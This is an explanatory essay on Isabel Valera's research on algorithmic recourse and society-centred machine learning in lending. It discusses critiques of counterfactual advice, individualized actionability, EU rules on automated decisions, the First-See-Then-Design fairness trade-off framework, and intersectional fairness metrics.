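Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera mention borrowing from family as one way to increase a bank balance. In their loan example, an applicant who borrows 5,000 from a relative reaches savings of 30,000 and gets the loan. The applicant is no better able to repay it and also owes the relative 5,000.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, made this objection to Valera's approach in general. They distinguish acceptance, a better decision, from improvement, a better real outcome. In their example, a hospital uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid, and an infected visitor might get in by taking cough drops, which don't cure the infection.

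The distinction matters to the applicant too, because lenders update their models. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) had already listed a stable model among the assumptions behind such explanations, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. If many people borrow from relatives, savings will stop predicting repayment, and a retrained model will give savings less weight. Someone who followed the old advice may then be refused again. A lender could promise to honour its advice, but König and colleagues point out that it would then be committing to decisions it knows are wrong.

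They propose changing the condition in the optimisation problem so that the action A has to make a good outcome likely enough, rather than change the decision: P(Y = 1 | do(A), x) ≥ γ, where Y = 1 means that the borrower repays and γ is now the required probability. Applicants who really become more likely to repay should get a better prediction from any accurate model, including next year's. This seems a better goal for loans than the one in Valera's 2020 papers, but it requires even more causal knowledge, since the lender has to know what makes people repay as well as how their features affect each other.

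A lender's predictions can get worse even when applicants become more likely to repay. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema and colleagues (2023) call recourse harmful if the model makes more errors across the population once people have acted on it. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 30% chance of repaying. A lender who refuses them all is right about 70 of them. If the applicants then follow the lender's advice and their chance rises to 55%, above its cut-off of 50%, the lender approves them all and is right about only 55 of them. But 25 more of them would repay, so accuracy alone seems too narrow a test of harm.

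*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) addresses several of these problems together. It models how advice changes both people's features and their real outcomes, and searches for a decision rule that remains stable when people respond. It still assumes that the lender has the causal model.

### Who chooses the advice?

Barocas and colleagues also doubt that features correspond to actions. An applicant told to "increase your income" might change jobs, which resets their length of employment to zero and may lead to another refusal. One who waits for a raise improves both income and length of employment, and may need less extra income than the explanation suggests. These examples support Valera's case for causal models, but they also raise a difficulty for her method, which treats an action as setting one feature at a time. She and her co-authors acknowledged in 2020 that a new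 job changes several features at once, and left this for later work.

Their other objection is to the power a lender gains when it picks one piece of advice out of many. It decides what is best for the applicant, and it may pick the advice that suits its own business. To choose well, it would have to know a great deal about the applicant's life, which is itself intrusive. An applicant who gets only advice may also never learn which facts counted most heavily against them. König and colleagues similarly distinguish advice from the information a person needs to contest a decision. That information has to reflect how the model works. An applicant therefore has reason to ask for both the advice and the information.

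Valera's group addressed part of this in Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*. Before their method produces any advice, applicants state which features they cannot change and how hard they would find it to change the others. Someone caring for a parent might rule out longer hours but accept a smaller loan. This is less intrusive than inferring a person's circumstances from other data, and it lets the applicant make part of the choice.

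The main finding is that many people may have no good option when they can change only a few features. The researchers used a simulated loan dataset with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. A reference method that used the dataset's true equations, and recommended only realistic combinations of features, found successful advice for 96% of applicants who could change all four. The share fell to 80% with three features, 54% with two and 22% with one. A faster method from the group found advice for 84% of applicants who could change only one feature, but only 26% of its recommendations led to a profile at least as typical as the applicant's current one.

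Preferences were easier to accommodate than outright limits. When simulated applicants ranked the four features by difficulty, the reference method still succeeded for 96%. The share told to change their hardest feature fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how heavily the method weighted the rankings. Some of those still told to do so may be unable to change that feature at all.

The researchers then invented a racial label that affected only which two features a person could change, not their finances. The advice still differed between racial groups in how much effort it required and how realistic it was, and non-white women fared worst. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed this. The study simulated all the preferences, so it shows that such gaps can arise but not how large they are among real borrowers.

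Budde and colleagues warn that recourse can backfire if people are blamed for not following advice they could never have followed. Like the 2020 paper on fairness, they suggest combining recourse with public support, which they say would need public and political debate. They add that subsidies might lead applicants to exaggerate their limits, which they have no reason to do when all they get is advice.

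## What does she want from regulators and from the companies that build these systems?

Valera wants companies to design decision algorithms together with regulators and the people those algorithms affect. She has said much less about which laws should require this. In the European Union, where she works, rejected applicants already have some rights to an explanation, but none of those rights includes advice on how to get a better result next time.

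### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

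The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both articles in the applicant's favour. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could get no useful information from either company, since the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency hasn't refused anyone.

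In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of a credit agency's automated check. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of how the agency had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

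This ruling comes closest to what Valera wants for applicants, but the Court described a counterfactual explanation, which may not show them the easiest way to get approved.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions in which a human takes part. If a company bases a serious decision on a high-risk system, such as a credit scoring or hiring tool, the person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Again, the company does not have to give advice. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers whom a lender assesses automatically can also ask for a clear explanation and for a person to review the decision.

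Some of this may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to give up the general ban in Article 22 and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made the same complaint. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, set out a different version for member states to discuss. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. That draft doesn't settle the matter, and the rights described above are those in the GDPR without these amendments.

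The AI Act changes moved faster. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained that the EU had separated them from the rest of the package to extend deadlines due in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reported that member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August, but it depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed to postpone those rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A lender could therefore argue that an applicant refused in December 2026 does not yet have the Article 86 right.

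### What her papers say about the GDPR

Valera's papers mention the GDPR mainly when reporting other people's arguments. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020), which she co-wrote, notes that some consider it a "legal necessity" to give people explanations and recommendations. It also reports that organisations are interested in counterfactual explanations partly because these are supposed to comply with the GDPR. The survey doesn't assess either claim. Valera doesn't offer her own legal reading of the GDPR in any of the talks and papers discussed here.

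Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, by contrast, started from the law. They argued in 2017 that the GDPR did not create a binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They then proposed counterfactual explanations, which companies could offer without revealing how their models work. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future, and recognised that the last of these aims went beyond what the GDPR asks for. Valera and her co-authors concentrated on that last aim and showed that counterfactual explanations often fail to achieve it. Their criticism is technical and does not imply that a company breaks the law by giving only a counterfactual explanation. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, such an explanation may well be legally sufficient.

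Karimi and colleagues are more direct about regulators in the survey, writing that oversight by a regulator "seems necessary", perhaps with random audits of both companies and applicants. Companies may pick the explanation that makes them look best, and applicants may exaggerate their circumstances. They also suggest that a rule could require companies to offer several different pieces of advice.

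They warn that the second idea conflicts with security and privacy. If a company shows a rejected applicant the most similar profile that it would have approved, the applicant can infer that it would refuse anyone more similar to them than that. The applicant might learn that a friend with a similar income would also be refused. Someone who collects enough of these answers can reconstruct the company's model. A regulator that wants more openness for applicants therefore has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable.

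### From owner-centered to society-centered design

Valera's broader proposal is society-aware machine learning (SAML), the project funded by her European grant. In its public description of the project, Saarland University says that "technology owners" have dominated the design of ethical algorithms, and that critics accuse this work of "strategically seeking to avoid legally enforceable restrictions". The university names no company and gives no example. The project's proposed remedy is to measure the goals of owners, consumers and regulators and optimise them together.

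She has kept to this idea since, including in the 2022 press release from Saarland Informatics Campus. The podcast PolL introduced her work in similar terms. In her November 2025 lecture abstract, Valera called for a shift "from owner-centered to society-centered AI", in which the values, goals and needs of all relevant stakeholders would be "first-class citizens" in AI development. Her article *Machine learning methods to profit society* appeared in the magazine *EU Research* in autumn 2026. Its abstract, on Saarland University's *Publications* page, repeats the argument that technology companies should not be the only ones to guide development. It refers to her in the third person, so the wording may be the magazine's.

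The project's report to the EU for February 2023 to July 2025, written partly in Valera's first person, describes a more ambitious aim for the work at Saarland University, which is to let stakeholders negotiate "towards a consensual algorithmic solution" that makes all of them better off. That is possible if an existing system is wasteful, for example if a lender turns away many people who would repay. Once nobody can gain without someone else losing, the parties have to compromise. The report also lists polarisation on social media as one of two areas of application, but the work it describes is about fair decisions, and the university's later summary of results does not mention polarisation.

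### How the proposal works for a loan

*First-See-Then-Design*, the 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues, including Valera, turns the proposal into a calculation. It calls the owner a "decision maker", the consumer a "decision subject" and the regulator a "social planner", and gives each a utility, a number that measures how well a decision rule serves them.

For the lender, this is expected profit. If p is an applicant's chance of repaying, a loan is worth p × interest − (1 − p) × loss on default, and a refusal is worth nothing. In the German credit experiment, an applicant gets 10 points for a loan they repay and −5 for one on which they default. A refusal costs them 1 point if they would have repaid and nothing otherwise. The regulator compares the average points of each group in one of two ways:

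- Egalitarian: make the gap between the groups, |U_A − U_B|, as small as possible.
- Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls: make the average of the worse-off group, min(U_A, U_B), as large as possible.

The two can disagree sharply. Take the earlier example, in which 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay. With the paper's points, the averages are:

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worse-off group |
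|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the repayers | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Approve everyone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Refuse everyone | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

An egalitarian regulator would prefer the lender to refuse every applicant, even though this leaves both groups worse off than either of the other rules. Only the lender's wish for profit counts against this rule. The framework has three parties but trades off only two numbers, the lender's profit and the regulator's score. The applicants' welfare matters only through the regulator's formula.

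To find the possible compromises, the researchers first train a model to predict repayment and then leave it unchanged. They try 100 cut-offs, each at ten levels of randomness. The chance of approval is σ(β(h − γ)), where h is the predicted chance of repayment, γ is the cut-off, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. β is lower for more random rules. With a cut-off of 0.5 and β = 10, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gets a loan 73% of the time. With β = 100, the same applicant is almost certain to get one. The researchers calculate profit and fairness for every rule, and discard any rule if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining rules form the Pareto front. The parties look at these rules before they choose one, which explains the paper's title.

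On the German data, a lender using rules with separate settings for men and women could keep about 98% of the maximum profit under the Rawlsian measure. Closing the egalitarian gap completely left the lender with less than 75%. A regulator who demanded equality without seeing these figures might not realise how much the lender's profit depends on the choice of fairness measure.

The next table shows the egalitarian results on new data for lending, hiring and sepsis treatment. The score is the share of the area between the worst and best observed results that a set of rules covers, so a higher score means better compromises.

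| Dataset | Same rule for all, fixed | Same rule for all, partly random | Separate rules, fixed | Separate rules, partly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Simulated hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Separate rules for each group helped far more than randomness did, but they are also the option a regulator is least likely to allow. If a lender set a lower cut-off for women, it would refuse some men because of their sex, which EU law generally forbids in access to goods and services. Gupta and colleagues limit separate rules to cases where such rules are legally and ethically permissible.

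The case for randomness assumes that a default costs the lender less than a repaid loan earns. In the German experiment, a default costs only 1% of the loan, while a two-year loan at 5% simple interest earns 10%, so it would be profitable to lend to anyone with more than a 9% chance of repaying. When the researchers varied these amounts in simulated data, randomness brought no improvement if a default cost at least as much as a repaid loan earned. Many lenders stand to lose far more from a default than they earn in interest, so this argument for lotteries does not work for them. Under the Rawlsian measure, randomness made little difference in any of the five datasets.

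The German figures also depend on a weak prediction model. It correctly classified 98% of the applicants it had trained on but only 72% of new ones. Since 70% of the people in this dataset are good risks, approving everyone would be right almost as often.

### When a formula misses the legal idea

A regulator who takes part in such a design has to express the law as a number. Kanubala and Valera's *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025) examines how this goes wrong for intersectional discrimination. This kind of discrimination arises from a combination of traits, such as being both Black and a woman, and adding up the separate effects of race and gender cannot explain it.

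Suppose two lenders have these approval rates:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Lender 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

At the first lender, being a woman and being Black each lower the rate by 10 points, so the rate for Black women is 20 points lower than for white men. At the second, only Black women have a lower rate, also by 20 points. A common type of measure divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 60/80 = 0.75 for both lenders. The paper's interaction formula distinguishes them. It takes the rate for Black women, subtracts the rates for white women and Black men, and adds the rate for white men, which gives 0 for the first lender and −20 points for the second.

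Kanubala and Valera created five datasets of 10,000 simulated loan applicants, with no bias, bias on one trait, additive bias, intersectional bias, or a mixture. The four measures they applied to the loan decisions were all close to zero when there was no bias. The measures rose with both additive and intersectional bias, and were higher for the additive dataset, but could not be used to distinguish the two. The size of that difference depends partly on how strong the researchers made each bias.

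Their formal definition is stricter than their own test because it requires no overall gap by gender or by race. The second lender would not qualify, since its average approval rate is 70% for women and 80% for men. Neither would the simulated dataset in which only Black women face bias, which better fits the paper's "compounded" category. This shows how hard it is to turn the legal idea into a formula, but it doesn't undermine the finding that existing measures mix up different causes.

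Kanubala and Valera cite Parris v Trinity College Dublin, a pension case about age and sexual orientation, as a clear example of intersectional discrimination. But in 2016 the Court of Justice found no discrimination on either ground alone and declined to recognise a combined form. Even with a better measure, a regulator might find discrimination that it has no power to punish.

### Who sets the terms?

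Some things applicants want are hard to score. An applicant may want a reason, or a chance to be heard, even if the decision stays the same. The GDPR treats these as rights, which a company must respect whether or not they are worth the cost. Gupta and colleagues accept that utilities "may be contested or imperfectly estimated", and recommend involving the people concerned and testing different values. That would help with inaccurate estimates, but not with rights that people think nobody should trade away.

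The choice of numbers also gives power to whoever makes it. In *First-See-Then-Design*, the researchers chose them, partly from earlier work, without involving any lender, applicant or regulator. In practice a lender would have the data, the model and the best knowledge of its own profits, and the recourse survey notes that companies are unlikely to give outsiders their data or models. Valera does not say in her project texts who would speak for applicants, or what would happen if the parties failed to agree. The framework could still help a regulator with the power to demand the full set of options, since the regulator could then see which fairer rules the lender had passed over.

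A company might also use consultation to avoid binding rules. One passage in *First-See-Then-Design* could encourage this by describing fairness as "a negotiated trade-off" rather than "a rigid constraint". A lender must obey discrimination law whatever the parties negotiate. But in the paper, the parties are also expected to respect regulatory constraints when they choose, and the SAML description begins with a complaint about attempts to avoid enforceable limits. The most plausible reading is that the law first rules out some options and the parties then negotiate over the rest, although Valera has not said this explicitly.

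A study she co-wrote gives a reason to be careful about consultation. According to Saarland University's summary of *Personalizing explanations in AI-based decisions* (2026), Uth, Niemitz, Valera and Langer asked 255 people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan. Participants ranked the features they could most easily change, then saw either no explanation or advice based on their first, second or last choice or on a random feature. They reacted better to advice based on their ranking than to random advice, and saw the bank as fairer and more attractive. It made only a small difference whether the advice matched what they had said they could do. The researchers warn against giving people superficial control. A bank could win goodwill by asking applicants what they want and then largely ignoring the answers, so a regulator would have to check whether the answers had any effect.
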